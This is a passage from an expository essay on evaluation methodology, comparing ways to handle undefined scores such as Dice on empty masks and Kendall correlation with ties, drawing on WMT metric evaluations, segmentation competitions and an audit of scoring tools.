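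The last column shows the best argument for zeros in a macro average. Under either of the other rules, one mistake among thousands of cases can lower the average by 0.10, but with zeros the absent class already counts as 0. Zeros also keep the number of classes in the average the same for every system.

The drawback is that even perfect predictions would score only 0.80 in this test. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), which classifies defects in semiconductor wafers, sets F1 to 0 for a class with no labels and no predictions. One of the paper's scores averages over eight defect classes, even if some don't occur in the data. If one class were missing, a perfect classifier would score 0.875. Rankings on a single test set would not change as long as no system predicted the missing class, but comparisons between test sets with different missing classes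 would be misleading.

Zeros lower a geometric mean more than an ordinary mean. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single 0 makes it 0. When trec_eval computes the geometric mean of average precision, it therefore raises any score below 0.00001 to 0.00001. With this floor, if nine queries score 0.5 and one scores 0, the geometric mean is about 0.17, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.45.

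### When nothing is the correct answer

The main objection is that the rule penalises a system for correctly finding nothing. If 90 of 100 scans are healthy, a perfect system has a mean Dice score of 0.10, the same as a system that outlines every real tumour perfectly but also marks a false tumour on every healthy scan.

*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill in fields from business documents, avoids this by counting a null value as correct when a single-value field is blank in the document. An invented value for such a field counts as a miss in both precision and recall. Because the benchmark treats an omitted field as an explicit null, a model that returns nothing gets credit for every such blank field, the outcome that supporters of a zero score want to prevent.

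Supporters can reply that the low average is harmless if readers use it only to compare systems on the same test. Every system gets 0 on the healthy scans, so the average depends entirely on the scans with tumours. Two systems with mean Dice scores of 0.5 and 0.8 on those ten scans have overall means of 0.05 and 0.08, and dividing by the share of scans with tumours recovers the original scores. A few stray pixels on healthy scans could reverse this ranking when two empty masks scored 1, but they cannot when two empty masks score 0.

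This protection has a drawback, because false alarms on healthy scans do not lower the score. Supporters of zero therefore need a second number that measures how often a system correctly marks nothing. *LIHE* (2025), a method for locating objects from a description, reports the share of images without a target in which the model marked nothing. Its main score also gives full marks for correctly marking nothing, but an evaluator who prefers zero could report the same share alongside a main score that gives zero in that case. A system that marks every healthy scan would get 0 on this second number.

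The second number has to be a rate of this kind. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* reports a separate F1 for cases that should be empty, but if an evaluator computed F1 for each case and counted 0/0 as 0, that F1 would be 0 for every system. Publishing both numbers also helps only if people use both, because developers still have no reason to reduce false alarms on healthy scans if a leaderboard sorts systems by the main score alone.

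## The view that undefined cases should be reported and left out of the average

Many evaluators want to leave undefined scores out of the average and report how many there were. They argue that the Dice score of two empty masks does not exist, and neither does the correlation of a constant list with any other list, so any number entered in its place is invented data. The average age at first marriage is treated the same way. People who never married have no such age, so they are left out rather than entered as 0 or 100, and a careful statistician states how many there were.

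Leaving these cases out also avoids the worst results of the alternatives. In the earlier example of 90 healthy scans and ten with tumours, the better system averaged 0.98 when undefined cases counted as 1 and 0.08 when they counted as 0. Leaving them out gives the system an average of 0.8, which is its mean Dice on the scans with tumours. A perfect system still scores 1, and a system that always returns nothing scores 0 because only the tumours it missed remain in its average.

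When an evaluator also reports coverage, readers can calculate the average under the other conventions. If M is the mean over the defined cases and c is the coverage, counting undefined cases as 0 gives cM, and counting them as 1 gives cM + (1 − c). With M = 0.8 and c = 0.1, these are the 0.08 and 0.98 above, and a reader who sees only the 0.98 cannot calculate the 0.8.

### A library default and a written policy

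Scikit-learn applies this view to Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Its *cohen_kappa_score* function returns NaN with a warning when kappa is undefined, though users can choose any value from −1 to 1 instead. Version 1.9, dated June 2026, added this option (scikit-learn, *Version 1.9*). For an undefined F1, however, scikit-learn returns 0 by default.

Xu, Quan and colleagues (2026) go further in *AbstRAG*, which tests a method for finding the passages in a document that bear on a claim or question. Their written policy is never to replace a missing value with a zero, a mean or any other substitute, and to record how many cases each average includes. The policy also separates failures from undefined scores. If the method retrieves nothing because the software failed, the case counts as a failure to find sufficient evidence. If the document contains no evidence for or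 against a claim, the claim is left out of the retrieval scores but still counts towards the accuracy of the final answers, where "no support found" can be correct.

Their published figures do not seem to follow the policy. One of their tests uses 323 scientific claims, 114 of which have no evidence to find. One of the measures, nDCG, is higher when a method ranks relevant passages nearer the top. It divides by the best score that any ranking could achieve, so it is 0/0 for those 114 claims. The method averages 86.4 on the 138 claims that the evidence supports and 85.7 on the 71 that it refutes. Leaving out the other 114 would give an overall average of about 86.2, but the published average is 55.7, almost exactly the result of counting them as 0.

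The same table also reports the share of claims for which the top five passages include all the necessary evidence. The published value is 87.0%, which matches 281 of all 323 claims but no whole number out of the 209 that have evidence. At least 72 claims without evidence must therefore count as successes, and an appendix table does define such cases as satisfied. These claims appear to count as successes on this measure and failures on the other, although the policy excludes them from both.

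This does not change the ranking of methods, since every method is scored on the same 114 claims, but it makes the differences between them look smaller. On the top-five measure, the new method leads a standard keyword search by 87.0% to 76.2%. If all 114 claims count as successes, it leads by about 80% to 63% on the other 209.

### Excluding two empty masks or every empty reference

Evaluators differ in which cases they leave out. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* leaves out only cases where the reference and the prediction are both empty, so a false alarm on an empty reference scores 0. In MONAI, an open-source library for deep learning on medical images, the default setting *ignore_empty* sets Dice to NaN whenever the reference is empty, whatever the system marked, and the average skips NaN values. The average therefore excludes false alarms on healthy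 scans as well as correct blank predictions.

The table shows the effect on a system with a mean Dice of 0.8 on ten scans with tumours, as its false alarms on the 90 healthy scans increase.

| Healthy scans with a false alarm | Average if only both-empty cases are left out | Coverage | Average if every empty reference is left out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.80 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 11% | 0.80 | 10% |
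| 10 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.80 | 10% |
| 90 | 0.08 | 100% | 0.80 | 10% |

MONAI's default leaves healthy scans out of the average, so a system that finds a tumour in every healthy patient scores as well as one that never raises a false alarm. The default still suits a study of outline quality. On a healthy scan, Dice can only be 0 or undefined, so it doesn't measure how accurately a system draws outlines. The default also averages every system over the same scans, because only the reference determines which scans are left out. A study of a screening tool would need a separate count of false alarms.

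Leaving out only the both-empty cases still penalises false alarms, but unevenly. In the table, the first false alarm lowers the average by 0.07 and the tenth by only 0.02. The first has a larger effect because the 90 correct blanks are left out, so its score of zero is averaged with only ten others. A stray pixel on one healthy scan therefore lowers the average about as much as missing a tumour that the system would otherwise have outlined with a Dice of 0.8.

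With *ignore_empty* switched off, MONAI scores two empty masks as 1 and a false alarm as 0. A user who wants to leave out only the cases where both masks are empty still has to write that rule separately.

Leaving out any score also makes the result depend on the order of averaging. Suppose a system outlines the liver with a Dice of 0.9 in each of two scans. A tumour appears only in the first scan, where its Dice is 0.3. The mean of the three defined scores is 0.70. Averaging within each scan first gives 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.75, while averaging within each structure first gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60. The three results would be the same if no score were missing. MONAI lets the user average over scans or over structures, so two teams can leave out the same cases and still report different numbers.

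### The NaN problem

The main objection to excluding undefined cases is that it also assigns them a value, though less visibly. Leaving a case out has the same effect on a system's average as giving that case the mean of the system's other scores. A system therefore gains from an undefined score whenever it would otherwise have scored below that mean.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) call this the "NaN problem" in *Ties Matter* and show how it affects the evaluation of machine translation. They used data from the 2022 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. One of its tasks ranks automatic metrics (programs that score translations) by how well their scores match those of expert translators.

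In one standard procedure, the evaluator compares the metric's scores with the experts' scores one source sentence at a time. Each sentence has translations from 13 to 15 systems, each scored by both the metric and the experts. The evaluator computes Kendall's correlation between the two lists of scores for each sentence, then averages the correlations across sentences. If either list is constant, the correlation is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average.

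Ties are common in these data because the experts' scores come from counting errors, and many good translations have none. In the English–German part, the experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence. Some metrics also produce many ties. MaTESe, which adds up penalties for the errors it finds, tied 71.9% of the pairs, while Metric-X, which predicts a score on a continuous scale, tied only 0.7%.

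If the experts give every translation of a sentence the same score, that sentence is left out of every metric's average. If only one metric's scores are constant, the sentence is left out of that metric's average alone, so constant scores can keep a hard sentence from counting against a metric.

To show that this could raise a metric's result, Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into equal-width buckets. With few buckets, many sentences dropped out, and the average correlation rose far above that of the original scores. They explain that translations of similar quality are hard to rank and usually have similar scores, so rounding turns these hard cases into ties.

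Suppose a metric scores three translations of one sentence 0.15, 0.55 and 0.95, in the same order as the experts, so the correlation is 1. It scores three translations of another sentence 0.81, 0.84 and 0.88, but puts only one of the three pairs in the right order, so the correlation is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. The average is about 0.33. If the scores are rounded into buckets 0.2 wide, the first three stay different, but the other three all fall between 0.8 and 1 and become equal. The second sentence's correlation is then undefined and is left out of the average, which rises to 1 even though the rounded scores contain less information than the originals.

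Missing sentences may not explain the whole rise in the experiment. Rounding can also turn a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which can raise the correlation for a sentence that stays in the average. Deutsch and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

Their comparison of two actual submissions gives cleaner evidence. On the English–German data, MaTESe ranked ahead of Metric-X, with an average correlation of 0.281 against 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences where both had a defined correlation, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281. These averages imply that Metric-X averaged about 0.21 on the other 360 sentences, so the sentences on which MaTESe gave no ranking were harder than the rest. MaTESe gained from the rule because it used a coarse scale, and Deutsch and colleagues do not allege that any team exploited the rule.

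They also include an artificial metric that gives every translation the same score. All its correlations are undefined, so it has no average, but their table lists it at 0.000. This puts it above REUSE, a real metric listed at −0.074.

Deutsch and colleagues prefer to replace the correlation with pairwise accuracy, which is always defined. They also consider counting undefined correlations as 0, but object that this would penalise a metric for giving equal scores when the experts' scores are also equal or nearly so. An evaluator could meet most of this objection by leaving out sentences where the experts' scores are constant and counting the correlation as 0 where only the metric's scores are. The experts' scores must have varied on the 360 sentences missing from MaTESe's average, because Metric-X's correlation was defined there. Counting those sentences as 0 would lower MaTESe's average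 to about 0.19, well below Metric-X's 0.270.

The narrower rule can still be harsh. If the experts found one small error in one of 14 translations, a metric that rated all 14 as equally good would get 0 despite being almost right.

### Missing results in competitions

Teams in a competition can also benefit from exclusion by submitting no result for a difficult case. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) examined 150 biomedical image analysis competitions, held up to the end of 2016 and comprising 549 tasks, in *Is the winner really the best?*. For 82% of the tasks, the organisers did not say how they handled missing results. Maier-Hein and colleagues report that several competitions ignored missing values when averaging.

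They used results from 56 segmentation tasks held in 2015 to test how much a team could gain from this. They ranked the algorithms by mean Dice, then removed an algorithm's results with a Dice below 0.5 and checked its new rank. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first. In 9% of the tasks, every participating team could have won. They argue that a team could find most of the results below 0.5 by looking at the images, without seeing the reference.

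Suppose a test has 20 images, the median number in these competitions. A team scores 0.85 on 15 of them and 0.2 on the other five, for a mean of 0.69, and loses to a rival with a mean of 0.80. If the team submits only the 15 good results and the organisers ignore the missing ones, its mean is 0.85 and it wins.

The 25% figure is an estimate of what was possible, and Maier-Hein and colleagues do not claim that any team cheated. It may be somewhat high, because the experiment used the true Dice scores to choose which results to remove, while a real team would sometimes guess wrong about which results would score poorly. Even so, an average that ignores missing results gives teams a strong reason to withhold results they expect to score poorly.

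Supporters of exclusion can fairly say that their argument never covered withheld results. A withheld result would have had a Dice score, such as 0.2, whereas the score of two empty masks is undefined. But a scoring program may record both as NaN and skip them. Before scores are averaged, the data therefore has to include the distinction in Xu and colleagues' policy between a failed retrieval and a claim with nothing to find.

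For a measure such as Dice, organisers can give a missing result 0. Choosing a penalty is harder for a distance with no upper limit, but organisers can rank the teams separately on each image, give a team last place wherever its result is missing, and average the ranks. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that when they repeatedly redrew the test images at random, the winner changed more often under this method than when they averaged the scores first and then ranked the teams. Organisers may therefore have to choose between a ranking that resists manipulation and one that depends less on which images are in the test.

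The study also led MICCAI, a major conference on medical imaging, to ask anyone proposing a competition for its 2018 meeting to complete a form based on the study's list of design choices. The form had 40 items, including the handling of missing data, and proposers had to fill in at least 90% of them. Organisers could still ignore missing results, but participants and readers would be more likely to know.

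### Reporting coverage and comparing shared cases

Supporters of exclusion can answer the NaN problem by requiring evaluators to report coverage beside every average and to compare systems only on cases where all of them have a defined score. At WMT, readers could have seen from the coverage figures of 773 and 1,133 that they should not compare the two averages. Metric-X came out ahead in the comparison on shared sentences.

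Coverage is often easy to report. MONAI's main Dice function can return the number of defined scores along with the average, but only if the user asks for it. When results are withheld, coverage can also be used to calculate bounds on the mean over all cases. The team that submitted 15 of 20 images has M = 0.85 and c = 0.75, so its mean on all 20 must lie between 0.64 and 0.89. That range includes the rival's 0.80, so the 15 results cannot show which team is better.

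Readers need to know the exclusion rule to interpret coverage. In the WMT data, MaTESe's low coverage was a sign of weakness because the metric had failed to distinguish between translations. If an evaluator leaves out only cases where both masks are empty, low coverage can be a good sign, since each false alarm adds a case to the average. In the table above, the system that raises no false alarms has 10% coverage, and the one that marks every healthy scan has 100%. With MONAI's default, coverage is 10% in every row, regardless of how many false alarms the system raises.

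Comparing systems only on shared cases prevents a system from gaining an advantage by avoiding hard cases, but it does not penalise the system for avoiding them. When the comparison is limited to the 773 shared sentences, MaTESe loses nothing for failing to rank the translations of the other 360, and Metric-X gets no credit for ranking them. The shared cases also tend to be easier, so the averages no longer describe the whole test. Restricting the comparison to the shared sentences raises Metric-X's correlation from 0.270 to 0.296.

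With segmentation masks, this repair can bring back the weakness of MONAI's default. Suppose one system leaves all 90 healthy scans blank and another marks tumours on 45 of them. If the evaluator leaves out both-empty cases, the first system has no Dice score on any healthy scan. The two systems then share scores only on the ten scans with tumours, so the comparison excludes the second system's 45 false alarms.

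*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* uses significance tests to compare each method with a common baseline on shared cases. The Dice tests cover between 3,250 and 3,267 cases, depending on the method and the training conditions. The tests of the distance between outlines always cover 3,268, because that distance has a value even when both masks are empty. The Dice tests therefore leave out at most 18 cases, or about 0.6%, which is probably too few to affect the conclusions. The share left out could be much larger in a dataset of mostly healthy scans.

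Adding systems also leaves fewer shared cases. If each of ten systems has a defined score on 90% of the cases, and the undefined cases are independent across systems, only about 35% of the cases are defined for all ten. A single metric that gives every translation the same score would leave no shared cases. Adding a third system can change the order of two others by removing some of the cases they share, so a public leaderboard would have to recompute old results with each new entry.

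Comparing two systems at a time keeps more cases, but may not produce a ranking. Suppose systems A, B and C each have one undefined score on a test of three cases. On the first case, B beats C and A's score is undefined. On the second, C beats A and B's score is undefined. On the third, A beats B and C's score is undefined. Each system then beats one rival and loses to the other, and no case has defined scores for all three.

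## The view that the measure itself should be changed

Evaluators who replace an undefined score with 1 or 0, or exclude it, keep the formula that failed. That is reasonable if the formula fails only on a few unusual inputs. If it often fails on ordinary data, it probably does not measure what the evaluator wants to know, and the evaluator should choose a different formula. Similar arguments favour Gwet's AC1 over Cohen's kappa and a debiased version of kernel alignment over the original, but the case for changing the measure is clearest for rankings with ties.

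In the 2022 WMT data, the experts tied 53% of pairs in English–German, 44% in English–Russian and 42% in Chinese–English, and Deutsch and colleagues expect ties to become more common as translation systems improve. An automatic metric is correct to give two flawless translations the same score, but Kendall's correlation gives no credit for this.

WMT's organisers tried to repair Kendall's correlation instead of replacing it, and used four versions between 2010 and 2022. One of them, last used in 2020, counts a pair of translations as wrongly ordered if the metric gives them equal scores and the experts do not. On the English–German data, this version ranks MaTESe 16th and GEMBA-GPT-4 15th of 18 metrics, because both produce many ties. The 2022 version ranks MaTESe second and GEMBA-GPT-4 first. Under the older version, breaking MaTESe's ties at random raises its score from −0.459 to about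 0.15, although random choices add no information.

### Pairwise accuracy with ties

Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the experts put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. T_h counts the pairs tied only in the experts' scores, T_m those tied only in the metric's scores, and T_hm those tied in both. Tau-b, the version of Kendall's correlation that WMT used in 2022, is

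tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

T_hm does not appear in the formula, so a correctly predicted tie earns nothing, and a constant list gives 0/0.

Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau-b with the share of pairs that the metric gets right, including ties:

acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

The denominator is the number of all pairs, so this accuracy is undefined only when there are no pairs, for example when a sentence has a single translation.

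In their example, experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which makes 15 pairs.

| | Scores | C | D | T_h | T_m | T_hm | tau-b | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9/√135 = 0.77 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Metric 1 gets one pair wrong, and Metric 2 gives different scores to four translations that the experts rated equally. Tau-b gives the two metrics nearly the same score, while acc_eq scores Metric 1 much higher.

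A metric that gave all six translations the same score would have an undefined tau-b and an acc_eq of 6/15, or 0.40. If the experts also rated all six equally, its acc_eq would be 1 and Metric 2's would be 0. The new measure therefore still assigns a value to two constant lists. That value is 1, the same score that supporters of the first view give two empty sets, but it follows from the rule for ordinary pairs without an exception.

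Giving full marks for shared ties is a problem when ties are common. If the experts tied a share t of the pairs, a constant metric, which ties every pair, scores t, while a metric that orders every pair at random scores (1 − t)/2. The constant metric therefore scores higher whenever t is above one third, as it is in all three of the 2022 datasets. On the English–German data, a constant metric has an acc_eq of 0.534 and ranks fourth of 18, while Metric-X scores 0.325 and ranks eleventh.

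### Tie calibration

Metric-X does badly because it almost never produces an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which treats small differences as ties. For each metric, the evaluator:

1. calculates the difference between the metric's scores for every pair of translations of the same sentence;
2. takes each of these differences in turn as a possible threshold;
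3. counts every pair whose difference is no larger than the threshold as a tie, and recalculates acc_eq over the whole test set;
4. keeps the threshold that gives the highest acc_eq.

For Metric 2 in the example, a threshold of 1 ties each translation with its neighbours. This matches three of the experts' ties but loses two correctly ordered pairs, so acc_eq rises from 9/15 to 10/15. A threshold of 5 ties every pair and gives an acc_eq of 6/15. Metric 1 does best with a threshold of 0 and stays at 14/15.

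On the English–German data, calibration moves Metric-X from eleventh to first, with a score of 0.605, and the constant metric from fourth to last, with its score unchanged at 0.534. A large enough threshold always reproduces the constant metric, so a full search over thresholds can never leave a metric with a lower score than that. REUSE, whose average tau-b is negative, also scores 0.534 after calibration. All 18 metrics then score between 0.534 and 0.605, and a reader who takes 0.534 to mean "right about half the time" would badly overrate the weakest ones.

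The threshold also creates inconsistent ties. If three translations score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third still ranks above the first. A threshold does not always carry over to new data either. The best threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 on the 2021 Chinese–English data was close to 0, and it worked poorly on the 2022 data, which had far more ties. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the comparison between metrics is still fair, because every metric gets its best threshold on the same test set.

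Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, challenged that reply with sentinel metrics, which they designed to expose faults in an evaluation. They added a tiny random amount to each score from GEMBA-MQM, a metric that uses GPT-4 and gives coarse scores. The noise was too small to change the order of two different scores, but it broke every tie at random. The noisy copy contains no more information than the original, so a fair evaluation should not rank it higher.

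They then removed pairs from the 2023 Chinese–English data to vary the share of human ties. When this share was low, the noisy copy did significantly better than the original. With no human ties, the copy would rank second and the original second to last. Calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but cannot remove them. When the experts never tie, each of the original's ties is therefore wrong, while a random order is right half the time. Real WMT test sets have between 15% and 53% human ties, so the unfairness also affects real data.

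Choosing the threshold on separate data does not fully solve this, because metrics with fine-grained scores are then at a disadvantage if the separate data and the test set have different shares of ties. Perrella and colleagues still prefer separate data, but say they have no clearly fair procedure to recommend. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites their results as a reason to investigate tie calibration further.

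### A correlation of differences

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a measure with no threshold, called Pairwise Difference Pearson. For every two translations of the same sentence, it uses the difference x between the metric's scores and the difference y between the experts' scores. Each pair enters twice, once in each direction, so the differences average 0. A single Pearson correlation over the differences from all sentences is then

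Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

A sentence with constant scores no longer makes the result undefined. If only the experts' or only the metric's scores are constant, any spread in the other set adds to its sum of squares (Σx² for the metric, Σy² for the experts) and pulls the correlation towards 0. If both are constant, the sentence has no effect on the result. The formula still gives 0/0 for a metric that ties every pair in the test set, and Dilanni and Deutsch set that result to 0.

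They tested the measure with a sentinel metric that takes only the translation as input, so it can measure fluency but not whether the meaning is right. On the 2024 English–German data, it ranked sixth of 26 under calibrated accuracy and 16th under the new measure. They also ranked two further rounds of human annotation from 2023 as if they were metrics. These came fifth and eighth under calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, and first and second under the new measure.

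The drawback is that large differences dominate, so one extreme score can distort the result. The new measure can also rank metrics differently from accuracy in simple cases. If the six translations in the earlier example were the whole test set, Metric 1 would score 0.71 and Metric 2 0.83, the reverse of their order under acc_eq. Swapping the two translations furthest from the rest lowers Metric 1's score more than spreading out four equal ones lowers Metric 2's.

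WMT has kept calibrated accuracy for individual translations, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. For whole translation systems, the 2025 round used soft pairwise accuracy, which Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) describe in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*. For each pair of systems, it compares a p-value from the human scores with one from the metric's scores. Each p-value indicates how strongly the scores favour one system over the other. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.30, the pair scores 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and the final score is the average over all pairs. Two nearly equal systems get a p-value near 0.5, so the evaluator never has to decide whether they are tied.

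In the 2025 results for individual translations, a sentinel that sees only the source text scored 0.193. It ties every pair of translations of the same source, so the human raters must have tied only about a fifth of these pairs, well below the one third above which tying everything beats guessing. General-purpose language models did poorly at this task. Claude 4 scored 0.352, against 0.558 for the best metric, although Claude 4 was near the top at comparing whole systems. Lavie and colleagues say that this result needs further analysis. Coarse scores may partly explain it, because they produce many ties between individual translations and few between averages.

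### Pooling counts before dividing

Another change keeps the Dice formula but applies it once, to counts pooled from all scans, as in the pooled F1 for Reddit comments. Dice is then undefined only if every reference and every output is empty. False alarms on healthy scans still lower the score, but in proportion to their size, so one stray pixel has almost no effect.

The same weighting by size lets large cases dominate the score. Suppose a test set has one tumour of 10,000 pixels and nine of 100 pixels. System A outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the other nine. System B outlines the nine small tumours perfectly and finds half of the large one. Neither system marks any healthy tissue as tumour.

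| | Pooled Dice | Mean Dice per tumour |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 20,000/20,900 = 0.96 | 0.10 |
| System B | 11,800/16,800 = 0.70 | 0.97 |

The pooled score puts System A well ahead even though the system missed nine patients out of ten. Pooled scores suit a study that measures total tumour volume, but not one that counts missed diagnoses.

The choice between pooling and averaging reversed a result at WMT in 2025, in a task that used character-level F1 to score how well systems marked translation errors. When the organisers pooled the characters within each language pair, GemSpanEval led AIP by 13.5% to 11.6%. When they averaged the F1 scores of individual segments instead, AIP led by 30.3% to 13.5%. Lavie and colleagues suggest that a few heavily weighted segments or languages pulled down AIP's pooled score. In English–Arabic, for instance, annotators marked many segments as entirely wrong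 because they were in the wrong dialect, and AIP's score there was 4.6% with pooling and 18.9% with averaging. Averaging also requires a rule for segments where neither the annotator nor the system marks anything, and that rule could account for some of the gap.

Pooling can also change what a correlation measures. An evaluator can avoid constant lists by calculating one correlation across the translations of all sentences, instead of one per sentence. Perrella and colleagues tried this with a sentinel that is given only the source sentence, so it scores every translation of that sentence the same. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the sentinel's pooled Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.54, compared with 0.45 for GEMBA-MQM, even though it had learned only which sentences are hard to translate. With one correlation per sentence, the sentinel fell to the bottom of the ranking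 and GEMBA-MQM tied for first.

### Splitting detection from overlap

An evaluator can also use two scores instead of one. A detection score measures whether the system correctly decided if there was anything to find, and an overlap score measures how well it marked what was there. Dice then applies only to scans with a tumour, where it is always defined.

Translation evaluation is moving in this direction. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that metrics are insensitive to small differences between good translations, then addressed the simpler problem of detecting translations with no errors. WMT (2026) added this detection problem as a separate task in that year's round, alongside marking errors and predicting quality scores.

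Two scores need not agree on which system is better. Suppose a test set has 90 healthy scans and ten with tumours.

| | Healthy scans left blank | Tumours found | Mean Dice, tumours found | Mean Dice, all tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 90 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| System D | 81 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

System C raises fewer false alarms, and System D misses fewer tumours. Their ranking on overlap depends on how the evaluator treats missed tumours. If the evaluator averages Dice only over the tumours each system found, System C leads because its four misses are left out, much as hard sentences are in the NaN problem. If misses count as 0, System D leads, but each miss then lowers both the detection score and the overlap score.

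Splitting a measure into separate scores can also bring back undefined values. Deutsch and colleagues divide pairwise accuracy into one score for predicting ties and another for ordering the other pairs. The separate scores show that COMET-22 is much better at recognising ties than at ordering translations that differ. But the precision of tie prediction is T_hm / (T_hm + T_m), which is 0/0 for Metric 2 in the six-translation example because it never predicts a tie. The Matthews correlation coefficient, used in WMT's new task, is also undefined for a system that labels every segment error-free, and for every system if a test set contains no error-free segments.

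Ranking systems on a leaderboard requires combining the scores into one. If the share of healthy scans left blank has weight w and the mean Dice over all tumours has weight 1 − w, System D leads by 0.83 to 0.77 when w is 0.5, and System C leads by 0.95 to 0.89 when w is 0.9. Scoring two empty masks as 1 and averaging over all 100 scans gives the same result as setting w to 0.9, because 90% of the scans are healthy. Under that convention the make-up of the test set determines the weight, whereas an evaluator who splits the score has to choose the weight and can publish it.

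## Whether a shared absence should earn credit: evidence from image segmentation

Medical image segmentation provides the best evidence on whether correct blank predictions should count towards an average. Many scans contain no lesion, experts draw the references, and researchers can inspect both the scoring software and the competition results.

The question matters for any AI system that may correctly report nothing, such as a language model searching a contract for a clause that isn't there. A system can easily give that correct answer without examining the input. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks models yes/no questions about chest X-rays and includes a plain grey image. Every model answered "no" for the grey image, which would also be the right answer for a healthy patient.

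### What 11 tools return for two empty masks

Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, audited 11 open-source tools that score masks, and updated the audit in 2025. They chose tools that compute at least one distance between outlines, handle 2D and 3D images, and run from Python or the command line. They compared the tools' methods and ran the tools on 80 pairs of tumour masks from mammograms and 1,559 pairs of organ masks from head and neck scans. They also tested each tool on pairs in which one or both masks were empty.

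The 11 tools gave the same Dice scores on ordinary masks, apart from tiny rounding differences, but they gave six different results when both masks were empty.

| Dice for two empty masks | Tools |
|---|---|
| 1 | MedPy, Metrics Reloaded, MISeval, MONAI, pymia, seg-metrics |
| 0 | Plastimatch |
| NaN | Google DeepMind |
| infinity | SimpleITK |
| error message | EvaluateSegmentation |
| empty string | Anima |

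Six tools out of 11 is weak support for a score of 1, because the tools are not independent. Podobnik and Vrtovec note that older tools influenced the design of newer ones. The audit also doesn't show how many published results depend on the choice.

The 1 listed for MONAI does not match its documented default. By default, *ignore_empty* is on, and MONAI returns NaN when the reference is empty. Whichever mask served as the reference, one of the two tests with a single empty mask should therefore have given NaN, but the audit lists 0 for both. All three results fit the code with *ignore_empty* off. The default is the same in MONAI's release 1.2.0 and in its development code, so it was probably the same in the audited release, 1.5.0. Podobnik and Vrtovec write that they left the tools' options at their defaults, apart from pixel size, but they may have made an exception for Dice or called a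 different function. Anyone who relies on the audit and runs MONAI with its defaults will get a different average from the one they expect.

Distance metrics give the strangest results. When exactly one mask is empty, MISeval returns a random positive number for the Hausdorff distance, so a missed tumour may be scored as a small error or a large one. The package seg-metrics returns 0 mm, the best possible distance, whenever either mask is empty. A system that never marks anything would get a perfect Hausdorff distance on every scan, although the same package would give it a Dice of 0 on every scan that contains a tumour.

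### One lesion in three scans

naga-karthik, in *What segmentation values to put when both GT and predictions are empty?*, posted a small example on the code-sharing site GitHub. A test set has three scans, and one of them contains a lesion. Model A always outputs nothing. Model B marks something on two scans and leaves the third blank. Suppose that Model B outlines the lesion with a Dice of 0.7, correctly leaves one healthy scan blank and raises a false alarm on the other.

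| Rule | Tool that behaves this way | Model A | Model B | Model B without the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty masks score 1 | MedPy | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Two empty masks score 0 | Plastimatch | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Leave out both-empty cases | Google DeepMind, if the user skips NaN | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Leave out every empty reference | MONAI by default | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model A ranks first only if two empty masks score 1. Under that rule, Model B cannot overtake it by outlining the lesion better. If Model B's Dice on the lesion is m, its mean is (m + 1)/3, which equals Model A's 2/3 only when m is 1, because a false alarm lowers the total by as much as a perfect outline raises it.

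The last column shows how much the false alarm lowers the score. Model B drops by 0.33 if two empty masks score 1, by 0.35 if the evaluator leaves out both-empty cases, and not at all under the other two rules. naga-karthik criticises Anima for ignoring false alarms on patients without lesions, since it averages only over patients with lesions. Leaving out both-empty cases works best in this example because it ranks Model B first and still penalises the false alarm. The penalty is large only because so few scans remain in the average.

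### The 2019 pneumothorax competition

A 2019 competition used the first of these rules on thousands of chest X-rays. Participants had to find and outline pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. According to SIIM (2019), the imaging society that ran the competition with the American College of Radiology, 1,475 teams took part and 352 submitted results in the final phase. Abedalla (2021), in *Chest X-ray pneumothorax segmentation using U-Net with EfficientNet and ResNet architectures*, describes the scoring rule. Each image got a Dice score, with two empty masks scoring 1, and the final score was the mean over all test images.

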